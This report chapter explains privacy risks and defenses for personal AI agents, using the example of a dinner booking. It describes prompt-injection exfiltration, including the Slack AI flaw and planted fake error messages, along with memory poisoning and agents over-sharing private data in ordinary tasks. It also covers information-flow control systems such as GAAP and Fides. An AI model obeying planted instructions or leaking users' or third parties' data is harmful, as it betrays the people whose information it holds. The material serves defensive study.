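This kind of theft requires an agent that has private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can send data out, so removing any one of the three stops it. The dinner errand needs all three, because the agent has the note about the sister, reads descriptions that restaurants wrote, and fills in a booking form. Taking away email wouldn't be enough to keep the agent from sending data out, since a search query or the address of a web page can also carry data to whoever receives it.

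Slack's AI assistant had a flaw of this kind in August 2024. The security firm PromptArmor found that an attacker could plant text for the assistant to read while answering someone else's question. The assistant could then put private details in a deceptive link that would send them to the attacker. Slack first responded that every member of a workspace can search its public channels and called this "intended behavior" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

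That was true, but it didn't address the danger, which was that the assistant read the attacker's public message alongside other people's private ones and might act on it. Slack later patched the flaw. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because the fix came before any documented harm.

Workplace agents still had similar problems two years later. A poster that AI Village published for the DEF CON 34 security conference describes an agent that leaked employees' Gmail and Zoom data in Slack threads with several users.

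#### Tampering with memory

Memory can make an attack last longer. Normally, an instruction in a restaurant's listing can affect only the task in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves part of the listing as a memory, the text returns in later sessions, when the listing is gone and the harness presents the memory as something the user once said. Even if the user correctly approves every step of a booking, a false preference for one restaurant might still influence the agent months later.

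Outside text can easily enter memory, as the pasted "remember this" passages did in Jarin and colleagues' audit. Those passages contained true details, so the audit didn't measure how often attempts to plant false details would succeed.

Leak rates from tests without an attacker may understate the risk. Staab and colleagues designed their benchmark so researchers can add poisoned context and tampered memories, but left these out of their main tests. Even without these attacks, the best model leaked in nearly half of the sequences.

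A user can limit the damage by occasionally reading the agent's saved memories and deleting any they don't recognise. This works only if the product shows everything it has stored, which several of the audited products did not. A harness can help more by recording where each memory came from, because something the user said on 3 March deserves much more trust than the same sentence from a restaurant's listing.

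### Uses that the terms permit

A company can also use data for a new purpose without an error or an attack, because its terms allow it. On 16 October 2026, Google changed its privacy policy, in which it had promised "We don't show you personalized ads based on your content" for material in Drive, Gmail and Photos. Ghedin (2026) compared the two versions in *Blink and you missed it* and reports that the promise no longer applies when a user chooses to share this material with other Google products where ads can be personalised.

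Ghedin reads the change as letting Google personalise ads using anything a user shares with Gemini or with AI Mode in Google's search engine. He doesn't expect Google to start searching through everyone's mail. He finds the wording vague and suspects that this is deliberate. The sentence doesn't name the services it covers or explain what counts as choosing, and although it permits this use of data, it isn't evidence that Google has started.

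The exception matters for personal agents because connecting Gmail to an assistant is how an agent gets its context. Suppose the user connects Gmail to Gemini so that it can find the sister's email about peanuts. If that counts as making the data available, Google could later use the email to help decide which ads the user sees. In contextual integrity terms, the sender, recipient, subject and information would stay the same, and only the transmission principle would change, because the user agreed to let Google search the mail for a dinner. The sister, who wrote to her sibling, would have no say in either use.

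Before the change, the technology journalist Jared Newman quoted the old promise in Fast Company Middle East and suggested watching whether it would last. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told him it was "unacceptable that it takes a journalist asking the company" to find out how a new AI feature might connect people's email to ad targeting.

Users who want the old promise to apply again can disconnect these services from Google's other products. Ghedin repeats Android Authority's advice to do this in the account's privacy settings, but he couldn't find the screen, possibly because he had never turned the connections on.

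#### Retention and training

Advertising is only one of the secondary uses a user has to check. Booking the dinner leaves copies of the data with the model provider, the booking site and the restaurant, and each has its own rules about how long it keeps the data and how else it may use it. Even one company's rules can be spread over several documents. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated three days before the advertising change took effect, supplements the company's general privacy policy, so a Gemini user has to read both.

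Four questions are useful for comparing providers.

| Term | What to check | Why it matters for the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | How long the provider keeps chats, memories and the results of tool calls | The sister's email may remain in a tool result after the user deletes the note about peanuts |
| Training | Whether the provider trains models on the user's data by default, and whether this includes data from connectors | A permission for "chats" might also cover mail that the agent read during a chat |
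| Human review | Whether staff may read conversations, and whether they keep separate copies | A reviewer could see news that the sister shared in confidence |
| Advertising | Whether data from connected services can personalise ads | The allergy could affect which ads the user sees |

These terms work independently. Opting out of training doesn't necessarily shorten how long a provider keeps the data, and a short retention period doesn't prevent the provider from training on the data before deleting it. Training is the hardest of the four to reverse, because a provider can delete a stored email on request but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it.

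People tend to think of their own typing when they read these terms, so they may overlook data from connectors. In the dinner request, the user types one sentence, but most of the personal information in the model's input comes from the calendar, the mailbox and memory, and much of it is about the sister.

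## Technical limits on who can see the data

A provider's terms govern what it does with data it already has. Technical limits can keep data from the model provider, which receives more than anyone else in the dinner errand. Separately, they can stop the agent from improperly disclosing data to outside parties, such as a restaurant, a buyer or a colleague.

Achieving one of these aims doesn't achieve the other. If the whole agent, including the model, runs on the user's laptop, no model provider receives the note about the sister's marriage, but the agent can still type it into the booking form. The assistants that leaked protected facts in Zhang and Ma's tests used open models of the kind people can run at home. Conversely, software that checks every outgoing message could keep the marriage out of the booking, but the model provider would already have received the note. Stanley, Verma and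 colleagues (2026) point out in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* that systems that keep data private during memory search and model processing don't protect it in the tool calls that follow.

### Checking each disclosure with GAAP

Information flow control, which computer scientists have worked on since the 1970s, labels data and checks the labels before allowing the data to be sent to a given recipient. Stanley and colleagues, at UCLA and Google, apply it to personal agents in a system called GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy). OAuth scopes limit which data an agent can reach, while GAAP limits where the data can go afterwards. GAAP usually runs on the user's own machine, next to the harness, and intercepts every tool call.

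In the researchers' running example, the user asks the agent to check in for an upcoming flight, and the airline needs details such as a date of birth and a passport number.

GAAP keeps the user's private details in a data store as named items, such as "date of birth". The model receives the items' names but not their values. If a task needs an item that isn't in the store, GAAP asks the user to enter it, or to confirm a value that it found in the user's files.

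**The plan.** The model can't call tools directly. It writes a short program, and GAAP's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. A simplified plan for the check-in might be:

```
1  look up "date of birth"
2  look up "passport number"
3  airline: check in, using the results of 1 and 2
4  if the result of 3 is "success", go to 5, otherwise go to 6
5  tell the user that check-in succeeded
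6  tell the user that check-in failed
```

GAAP labels each value from the store with the value's name, and anything the plan derives from that value carries the same label. Data from elsewhere gets a label too, such as the path of the file it came from. Labels also carry over to choices based on labeled data. In one of the researchers' attacks, a planted instruction tells the agent to make one tool call if the user has diabetes and a different one if not. Neither call mentions diabetes, but an attacker who sees which one arrives learns the diagnosis. GAAP therefore gives both calls the label of the value that the choice depended on.

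**The annotations.** An annotation is a short description of a tool, which someone writes in advance. It identifies who receives the data in a call, and which arguments the service might later return. For email, it looks roughly like this:

```
send_mail(to, subject, body)
  outside party:             the address in "to"
  may return in the result:  subject, body
```

GAAP lets the user give permission for one correspondent instead of for email in general. The researchers annotated a food-ordering tool to specify that its response may repeat the items ordered but never the password. Without an annotation, GAAP assumes the service could return everything it has received.

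Each row of the permission table contains a private item, an outside party, and "allow" or "deny". The table starts empty and fills as the user answers questions. The user can also allow a disclosure once, or change an answer later.

GAAP keeps a disclosure log of every private item it sends to each outside party. When that party sends data back, even weeks later, GAAP gives the data the labels of the items it might contain.

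These parts combine into a simple rule. Let D be the set of labels that apply to a call, and R the set of outside parties who would receive its data. GAAP looks up every pair (d, r), with d from D and r from R:

- if the table allows every pair, the call goes ahead
- if it denies any pair, GAAP blocks the call
- if it denies none but has no entry for at least one, GAAP pauses and asks the user

Suppose the user has already let the airline have both details. After check-in, the user asks the agent to fetch the confirmation from the airline and email it to a friend.

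| Call | Labels | Recipient | Table entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check in | Date of birth, passport number | Airline | Both allowed | Allowed |
| Email the confirmation | Date of birth, passport number | Friend | None | Referred to the user, who refuses to share the passport number |
| Try the same email a week later | Date of birth, passport number | Friend | Passport number denied | Blocked |

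The log makes the second result possible. The confirmation came from the airline, so without a record of what the airline had received, GAAP could only prompt the user for permission to share "the confirmation", and the user would have to remember that it might include a passport number.

GAAP doesn't scan the confirmation for the passport number, so it may block a harmless document unless an annotation specifies that the airline never returns passport numbers.

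#### How GAAP performed

Stanley and colleagues assembled 20 tasks, from ordering food to assessing cardiac risk before a hip replacement, with 48 tools on 10 MCP servers. They tried seven attacks on every task. Some put instructions in a file or a list of coupons, and others planted them earlier in the conversation. In one, a file contained a fake error message with instructions to fix the problem by emailing a list of the user's files to an outside address.

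GAAP was compared with three other agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol. One had no added protection, one had a second model to judge each tool call, and one used Conseca, an earlier system from Google. All seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against the unprotected agent. Five succeeded against the agent with the judge, and five against the agent using Conseca. GAAP blocked every attack on every task.

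The researchers built this test around the threats GAAP is meant to stop, and some of the attacks were relevant to only two of the tasks. GAAP's design is a better reason for confidence than its perfect score. If the labels, annotations and permissions are right, ordinary software blocks improper calls whatever the model outputs. The judge and Conseca both depend on a model to determine what is safe, and the model can be wrong.

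GAAP's protection reduced task success by up to 10%. On the researchers' own 20 tasks, GAAP completed two fewer than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and 10% worse on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks often require unexpected steps. For both benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user would approve every disclosure, so more tasks would probably fail if a user refused some.

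Many of the failures happened because the model had to write instructions before seeing the results. In one plan, a second model had to find the latest email about resetting a password. The second model chose a message from a suspicious address, and the plan then used that address. Another plan did not allow a second purchase attempt, so the agent gave up when the shop asked for a one-time code. GAAP can return results to the model for a new plan, but the labels on those results then apply to every call in that plan.

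GAAP is also slow. Tasks on the two benchmarks took 188 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds without protection. The model's cost per task rose from about 18 to 51 US cents.

Users also have to answer questions. Over 100 tasks, 80 of them variations on the original 20, GAAP averaged 1.5 questions per task and Conseca averaged 0.2. Without the permission table, which saves users' answers, GAAP's average was 3.8. Saving answers cut the questions for one task from 57 to 7. Approval fatigue is a particular danger because GAAP enforces an "allow" even if the user chose it carelessly.

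#### What GAAP takes for granted

GAAP's guarantee depends on correct annotations. When Muse gave Matt Robb's home address to a keyboard buyer, a system like GAAP could have asked Robb first, but only if the annotation for Marketplace messages identified the buyer as the recipient. If it listed only Facebook, and Facebook already had permission to hold the address, the message would have gone out without Robb being asked. The researchers' own annotation for `send_mail` lists the recipient but not the email company, although they point out that both receive the message. They hope volunteers will maintain a public library of annotations that anyone can check.

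Users also have to keep private data out of their prompts, because GAAP treats whatever they type as public. For example, they would need to ask "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" without stating their age. This is unnatural, and people will forget. In the dinner request, the day, the sister and the £60 limit are all in the prompt, so GAAP protects none of them. The names of items in the data store are also public, so an item called "sister's peanut allergy" reveals the allergy to the model provider before anyone looks up its value. Naming it "guest's dietary needs" would avoid this.

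GAAP protects confidentiality but doesn't ensure that the agent acts correctly. The agent can still book the wrong Thursday or delete a calendar event. A prompt injection in a restaurant's listing can also make the agent choose that restaurant, as long as no private data goes to a party the user hasn't approved.

The labels can be too coarse for email. If the agent extracts the allergy from the sister's email, the extracted sentence inherits the email's label. The user may then have to decide whether the restaurant can have the contents of that email, even though the agent is sending only one line. Saving the allergy as its own item makes the question clearer and lets the user approve sharing only the allergy.

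None of this involves asking the sister. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a related design in which the person the records are about is at first the only trusted recipient and must authorise any others. For the allergy, the sister would have to give that authorisation, and asking her before every dinner isn't practical.

### CaMeL, Fides and Conseca

GAAP controls where data goes. CaMeL, Fides and Conseca also try to stop hostile text from changing what the agent does.

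CaMeL and Fides divide the work between two models. One, the planner, works from the user's request and can use tools. The other, a quarantined model without tools, reads emails and web pages. Its answers go into variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. An instruction in a restaurant's listing can still distort the quarantined model's answer, but it can't make the planner send an email.

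Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data x and y, the result is untrusted if either source is, and its permitted readers are

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

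Suppose only the user and the user's sister may read the sister's email, while they and the restaurant may read the booking confirmation. Only the user and the sister may read a summary of both. The agent can send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it, so it could send the summary to the sister but not to the restaurant.

| System | How it controls the agent | What it relies on | Tasks completed |
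|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The planner writes the whole program before any tool runs, and each value carries a record of its source and permitted readers | A trusted request and planner, and a correct policy for each tool | None of AgentDyn's tasks, according to Stanley and colleagues |
| Fides | Software checks labels before each call. The planner may open a variable, but untrusted contents then restrict its later calls | A trusted request and planner, and correct labels and policies | About 50% on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent (GPT-4o) |
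| Conseca | An isolated model writes rules for the task from trusted information, and ordinary software enforces them | The model's judgement in writing the rules | 12 of 20, compared with 14 without rules (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

The figures come from different tests and mostly from old models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Better models narrow the gap. In the travel tasks, Fides completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. With its checks on, Fides stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues judged to be real, while the unprotected agent let 152 through.

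*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes how Conseca tailors its rules to the task. If the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the rules might allow replies to addresses at the user's company and forbid deletions. The model that writes the rules never reads the emails, so an attacker can't use them to influence it, but it also can't foresee what a request such as "do what my manager's email asks" will require. The rules also constrain the call without tracking where its data came from, so a rule that permits email to the restaurant doesn't necessarily keep the sister's news out of the message.

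CaMeL and Fides have a similar gap when nobody is attacking. They assume that the planner behaves properly until untrusted data reaches it. Fides can allow a disclosure that the reader list forbids if the decision rests only on trusted data, because the user presumably intended it. The leaks in ordinary tasks, where an agent wrote too much, are a good reason to doubt that assumption. GAAP doesn't make this assumption about the model, but the user must answer more questions.

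#### Why strict rules block useful work

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured how much task completion falls when a system keeps untrusted data away from important actions. Their system makes one complete plan for each request and rejects it if the labels break a rule. None of the attacks they tried on AgentDojo succeeded, but turning the label checks on cut task completion from 53% to 29%. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside information to choose an action, which many legitimate errands have to do. The dinner is one of them, since the agent chooses a restaurant from descriptions the restaurants wrote.

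A person can approve the exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a system built on Fides that lets the user vouch for a piece of untrusted data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out all ten. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals than Fides.

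Kolluri and colleagues also object to comparing these systems with an unprotected agent that never stops to ask for approval. They argue that, in practice, products without label checks ask for approval before important actions, so a fair comparison should count those interruptions. This seems right for personal agents, where the realistic alternative to a label check is usually another approval prompt.

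Labels can also miss information. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking copied data misses cases where a model may rephrase a fact, act on it, or save it to memory and use it in a later session. On 400 test scenarios, their own tracker was substantially better than Fides at detecting such flows. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who sees which tools Fides calls, and in what order, might infer something private.

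All these systems still send a lot of data to a model provider. If the quarantined model runs on a company's servers, that company receives the emails the model processes. GAAP goes further by treating the model provider as another outside party, so a stored value reaches the model only if the user allows it. But if the model needs the user's allergy information to judge a menu, the user must share it or do without that help.

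### Keeping data from the model provider

#### Processing on the device

The most direct way to hide data from a model provider is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. The user still has to trust the maker of the device, the software that runs the model, and anyone else who can unlock the device. Connected services still receive the data they need.

The main drawback of keeping data on the device is that the assistant can do less. Apple's assistant processes data on the device where possible, but still uses the cloud for agentic tool use and complex reasoning, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The dinner errand needs both, so it would use the cloud.

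Memory is another constraint. Zhang and Ma estimate that a person says or hears about 10,000 tokens of conversation a day, which adds up to nearly a million within a few months. Some cloud models can process that much text at once, but the user would have to upload it. A local agent relies on memory search, which may miss relevant information.

A local model can still do narrow jobs, such as finding the sentence in a user's email that mentions an allergy and passing only that sentence to a stronger model in the cloud.

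#### Private cloud computing

A private cloud, in this sense, is a set of servers designed so that even the company running them can't read what they process. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for work that its devices can't handle. Before a device sends a request, the server must provide an attestation, a cryptographic proof of the software it is running. Converge Digest explains that the device can check this proof against a public log. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

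Apple sets five requirements for the system:

- **Stateless computation:** the server uses the data only for the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the protection comes from the technical design and not only from a company policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no special way in, even to fix a fault.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one user without attacking the system more broadly.
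- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can check that the servers run the published software.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). InfoQ (2026) points out that Apple's most privacy-sensitive cloud work will now run on machines that Apple neither owns nor operates. If attestation works as intended, it shouldn't matter much who owns the data centre. But users now depend on more companies, because the protection also relies on Nvidia's graphics chips and Intel's processors. Google Cloud describes the software that hosts the system as open source, which lets outsiders check that layer too.

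Google launched a similar system for its own models, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's technical brief describes servers that run only attested software and that administrators can't access. The servers also verify one another and encrypt the data that passes between them.

Google hired a security firm, NCC Group (2025), to review the system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days examining the overall architecture, the encrypted connections and the platform for Google's AI chips. The review is useful evidence about the design, but it excluded the phone apps that send data to the system and an AMD-based computing platform on which the system is partly built.

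Users of either system have to trust the hardware. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who pointed to published attacks on such protected hardware and the risk that a manufacturer with the keys could give someone else access. Most users can't check an attestation themselves, so they also depend on their device's software to check it properly and on researchers to keep inspecting the code.

The main drawback for users is less choice, since they can use only the models and features that the company runs inside the protected system. Google first used Private AI Compute for suggestions from Magic Cue, a feature of its Pixel 10 phone, and for summaries in its Recorder app, according to TechInformed. The system does not protect data that a user gives to another company's agent. Since the servers keep nothing between requests, the agent's memory has to be kept elsewhere, such as on the device or in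 encrypted storage.

A private cloud doesn't limit what the agent does with the model's output. If the model produces a booking form that includes the sister's medical history, the protected server returns the form and the harness sends it to the restaurant.

#### Changing the prompt

A user can also remove or alter private details before the prompt leaves the device, without the model provider's cooperation. Yang and Iqbal developed PromptPET to do this. They assume the provider answers properly but also uses each prompt to build an advertising profile of the user.

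PromptPET uses a model on the user's computer to find sensitive details and score how much each one matters to the answer, from 0 to 1. It then applies one of four changes to each detail. Yang and Iqbal give the example of a 35-year-old in Mountain View who has depression and wants a therapist nearby.

The table shows how each change performed when the researchers applied it to every sensitive detail they detected. They used 2,182 real messages to a chatbot, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the provider. A privacy score of 1 means the altered prompt revealed nothing about the profile that the original would have produced. The usefulness score compares the reply to the altered prompt with the reply to the original. It is below 1 even for unchanged prompts because a model's replies vary.

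| Change | Example | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Redaction | "35 years old" becomes a blank | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Abstraction | "Depression" becomes "health" | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Replacement | "Mountain View" becomes "Palo Alto" | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Noise | A request for a dentist goes in next to the one for a therapist | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| PromptPET's choice for each detail | A mixture | 0.78 | 0.75 |

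With noise, the provider answers both the real request and the invented one, and PromptPET deletes the answer to the invented one. Noise works so well at this setting that choosing among the four changes has almost no added benefit. PromptPET selected noise for 84.8% of the details. The choice matters more when the user wants lighter protection, because abstraction then works slightly better than noise.

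However, noise leaves the true detail in the prompt. The provider still receives the request for a therapist, but can't easily tell whether that request or the one for a dentist is real. This may spoil an advertising profile, but it hides very little from an employee who reads the conversation or someone who steals it. The privacy score measures how well the profile matches the original, so 0.78 doesn't mean 78% of the details stayed secret.

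PromptPET protected the profile and kept the reply useful for 73.8% of the messages. For another 17.5%, the profile remained largely recoverable, often because the rest of the message revealed the detail. The reply lost too much of its usefulness in 7.6%, and 1.1% failed on both counts. The provider took 4.7 seconds to reply to the original message, and PromptPET added a median of 11.6 seconds. The local model, which the researchers ran on a professional graphics card, needs about 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so many laptops couldn't run it.

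The user has to trust the local software to find the sensitive details and hope the provider doesn't compare prompts over time. Yang and Iqbal tested single messages and left such comparisons for later work. The comparisons matter for a personal agent because it may call the model several times in one errand and return to the same subjects for months. If the invented details change each time but a real one, such as a peanut allergy, keeps appearing, the provider could soon tell which is real.

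The changes are also riskier for an agent than for a chatbot. PromptPET can delete an unwanted paragraph about dentists, but it can't cancel a booking at a second restaurant. Replacing Cambridge with Ely would send the user to the wrong city, and an invented shellfish allergy could end up in the kitchen's notes. PromptPET's tests didn't involve tool calls, so its usefulness score is little evidence of how often such errors would happen.

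For an agent, a named placeholder like those GAAP uses is often safer. The model can write a plan that puts "user's phone number" in the booking form, and the harness can fill in the number without showing it to the model. This works only for facts that the model can pass on without reasoning about them.

### What the restaurant must still learn

In the dinner booking, the model can place the user's name and phone number in the form without receiving either one. The allergy is harder to hide from the model because it affects which restaurants are safe. If the booking site has a filter for peanut-free menus, the harness could fill in the allergy there without showing it to the model. But the filtered results could still reveal it, and GAAP would require permission before returning them to the model.

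The table compares the methods, assuming that the booking succeeds.

| Set-up | What the model provider can read | What the restaurant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial agent | The request, the free hours, the allergy, and anything else from memory or mail that enters the model's input | Name, time and allergy |
| GAAP with a commercial model | The request, the names of stored items, and any values the user lets the model have | Name, time and allergy |
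| Model on the user's device | Nothing | Name, time and allergy |
| Attested private cloud | Nothing, if the hardware and software work as designed | Name, time and allergy |
| PromptPET with a commercial model | The altered request, often with the true details still in it | Name, time and allergy, if no invented detail gets into the booking |

The last column is the same throughout because the restaurant always needs a name and a time to reserve the table, and it needs to know about the allergy to keep peanuts out of the food. Disguising any of these details would defeat the purpose of the booking, and disguising the allergy could be dangerous.

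Software can still limit what else goes into the message. With GAAP, the user could allow the restaurant to have those three items. If the agent then added a sentence about the sister's marriage from a stored note, the message would carry another label, and GAAP would pause and prompt the user. Running the model on the device or in a private cloud would keep the note from the model provider. Stanley and colleagues regard the two protections as complementary, and a user would need both to keep the note from the restaurant and the model provider.

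None of these methods controls what a service does with data after receiving it. If the restaurant keeps the allergy in its customer records, or the booking site shares it with another company, the user can check GAAP's log to see what the agent sent and when, but GAAP can't take the information back.

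## The rules that connected services set for agents

The agent in the dinner errand may be unable to book a table even if the user approves every prompt. The booking site may have no interface for agents, or may offer one only to companies it has chosen. It may also charge for each request or forbid automated bookings in its terms. OAuth records what the user allows, but the service decides what to offer, to whom and on what conditions, and it can change those conditions after the user has come to depend on the agent.

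### Google's rule for Workspace

Google changed its conditions on 24 November 2026. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the general release of two routes into Gmail, Calendar and the rest of Workspace. One is through MCP servers that Google hosts, and the other is a command-line tool for agents that run in a terminal, on a virtual machine or in a similar local environment. From 1 February 2027, AI agents must use one of these routes instead of the ordinary programming interfaces (REST APIs). Software without AI, such as a nightly backup, can keep using the REST APIs.

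The rule is part of a new contract for developers, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum. The contract's central sentence, quoted in Smith's *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026), applies to agents and to any other tool that a harness or a model controls. That sentence mentions only Google's MCP servers, but Google's account of the Addendum also allows the command-line tool, according to KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents*. When developers register their software, they tick a box to declare whether it is an agent, and the Addendum forbids them from disguising an agent.

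Smith thinks this very broad definition plausibly covers a personal script that feeds its owner's inbox to a model. If so, it also covers someone who runs OpenClaw at home and connects it to Gmail through the old interface. Google hasn't addressed hobby use directly.

An agent that misses the deadline may keep working. According to Smith, Google will hold it to the limits of the standard usage tier, whatever its developer pays, so it may run slowly and in breach of contract. Google can also restrict or remove the agent's access, or suspend the account.

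Suspension is a bigger threat to people who run their own agents, because the account they use as developers may also hold their mail. In late November, developers protested after Google suspended a programmer's account in a dispute involving Antigravity, its coding tool. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that Google then changed Antigravity's terms so that users who break them lose access only to that tool, not to their whole Google account. The Addendum is a separate contract, so the same promise may not apply.

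### What the access costs

Google will start charging heavy users for MCP requests on 1 April 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the prices from Google's developer guide. The free tier allows up to 5,000 requests a day, per project and per app. The paid tier costs $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, depending on the type of request, with discounts for large volumes. Developers on the paid tier pay for every request, including the first 5,000 each day.

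All of an agent's users share the developer's free allowance. An agent that makes 20 Gmail requests a day for each user can serve 250 people for free. With 10,000 users, it would make 6 million requests in a 30-day month, which would cost $600 to $3,000 before any discount, or 6 to 30 cents per user. That is small compared with the cost of running the model.

Google told The Information that over 99% of active developers whose agents use Workspace make few enough requests to stay on the free tier. That figure counts developers, and most people probably use one of a few large agents, so it doesn't show how many users have agents on the free tier. The price looks like a minor objection for ordinary errands, but it becomes a serious one for an agent that reads a whole mailbox.

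### What the agent may keep

The Addendum also governs data after it has left Google. Smith lists these conditions:

- The developer may process Workspace data only "to fulfill active, user-authorized tasks".
- The developer must delete the data when the user disconnects the agent.
- Google can limit the retention of "Google Technical Information" to 30 days. This includes embeddings, memory indexes, user profiles and maps of an organisation that the developer builds from Workspace data.
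- The developer may not use the data to train, fine-tune or evaluate models, to distil one model into another, or to build a product that competes with Workspace.

Google reserves the right to impose the 30-day limit, so it may not apply to every agent. Where it does apply, it changes what an agent with a long-term index of the user's mail can do.

Suppose the agent indexes a mailbox of 50,000 email threads on 1 March and must delete that index by 31 March. On 10 April, the user asks which restaurant made their sister ill two years ago. The agent can still search Gmail for her email, but she wrote "came out in hives after the satay". A live search for "ill" and "restaurant" may miss that, while an index of embeddings could match it by meaning. The agent might need several searches with different words, and it could still conclude that no such email exists.

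The developer could instead rebuild the index every month. If each thread takes one request, rebuilding one user's index takes 50,000 requests, which would use up ten days of the developer's free Gmail allowance. On the paid tier, it costs $5 to $25 per user each month, compared with the 6 to 30 cents for everyday use. It is also unclear whether rebuilding an index in case the user asks something later counts as an "active" task.

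The agent might have to delete even the short note about peanuts after 30 days if it learned of the allergy from the sister's email, because the note would arguably be part of a profile built from Workspace data. If the user typed the same fact into the chat, the Addendum wouldn't apply to it. An agent therefore has to record where each memory came from to know which ones to delete. It could also ask the user to state the allergy directly, which would give the note a source outside Gmail.

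Much of this is good for users. Several of the products in Jarin and colleagues' audit revealed facts after the researchers had deleted them, and a contract that requires deletion gives Google a reason to act against a developer who keeps data. A 30-day index also gives a thief less to steal. But users can't easily check whether a developer has complied, and Google probably can't either once the data is on another company's servers. The terms also restrict only the developer. Google's own use of the mail depends on its privacy policy, including the advertising exception that Ghedin described in October.

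### Which tools Google offers, and to whom

An agent that uses the MCP servers can do only what their tools allow, even if the user's grant covers more. The table applies Smith's 26 November comparison of the servers to the dinner.

| Step | Available to all developers? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Find a free evening | Yes | None |
| Add the dinner to the calendar | Yes | None |
| Create a separate calendar for the agent's events | No | The agent has to write to a calendar that already exists |
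| Find the sister's email about peanuts | Yes | None |
| Download a menu attached to an email | No | The user has to open it |
| Email the sister | Only as a draft | The user has to send it |
| Revise that draft | No | The agent writes a second draft and leaves the first one behind |

Without a tool to create calendars, an agent can't keep its events on a separate calendar, which undermines the narrow `calendar.app.created` scope. A rule meant to make agents safer may therefore lead some agents to use a broader scope.

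The limit on sending email is less of a problem for the dinner, because the user reads the invitation in Gmail and presses "send", which is much like an approval prompt that the agent can't bypass. But drafts aren't much use to someone who wants an agent to answer routine mail while they are away.

Gmail's server has tools for sending, replying and forwarding, but according to Google's documentation on 26 November, only partners could use them. Google had not explained who could become a partner. Smith points out that Anthropic advertises all three functions in its connector for Claude. A user could therefore grant two agents the same OAuth scopes and find that only one can send email.

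These details may change before February. A further report, on 27 November, said Google had since changed the documentation. Google told The Information it is working to close the gap between the old interfaces and the new servers. The consent page shows only the scopes, so the current list of tools is worth checking before choosing an agent.

### Google's case and the developers' objections

Google says it aims to safeguard users' data and protect its systems from automated misuse. Two of its executives set out the security argument in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' summary of their post, the MCP servers and the command-line tool require the user's confirmation before an agent sends email, changes who can open a file, or edits in bulk. Google checks each call against the organisation's permissions and its rules on data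 loss. Administrators can see which agents have access, audit what they do and revoke that access.

These improve on a token that works for any call within its scope. A confirmation required by Google would also protect users whose harness never asks for one, though how much depends on how the confirmation reaches them. If it goes through the harness, as an MCP elicitation does, a malicious harness could answer it without showing it to the user.

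Google has promised other controls that existing scopes can't provide. Approvals with a time limit, which would let a user give an agent access for only as long as it takes to book dinner, are "coming soon". Google also says users and administrators will be able to stop agents from reading messages in Gmail and particular files and folders in Drive, but it hasn't given a date. Many of the existing controls are for administrators, which personal Gmail accounts don't have.

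The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers. Peter Liu, whose company Compound makes agents for financial services, has to rebuild the connector that reads his customers' calendars, and he thinks Google wants agents on MCP so it can constrain them. Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which builds its own agents on Workspace, suggested that the firm might have to leave Gmail. Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, uses one outside agent to sort his mail and Claude to draft replies. He worries more that Google's agents will end up with privileges that no competitor has.

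Google says its own agents, including the Gemini agent it sells to companies, are subject to the same rules. But the same rules can affect companies differently. An outside developer that has to delete its index after 30 days must fetch the mail again and perhaps pay for each request, while Google can search the original messages on its own servers. Google also sets the prices, chooses the partners and decides which tools to build next. This doesn't prove that Google designed the rule to hurt its rivals, and the security benefits don't depend on its motives. Google could answer much of the criticism, without giving up any safeguards, by publishing its criteria for partnership and opening the sending tools to any developer who passes a security review.

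### Agents that use the user's own login

An agent can avoid these limits by opening the website in the user's browser. It could write the email to the sister on Gmail's website and press "send". KBY Technologies points out that Google's post is unclear about whether the new rule covers tools that control a browser. If strict rules for connectors lead people to use browser agents instead, privacy could suffer, because a logged-in browser exposes almost everything in the account.

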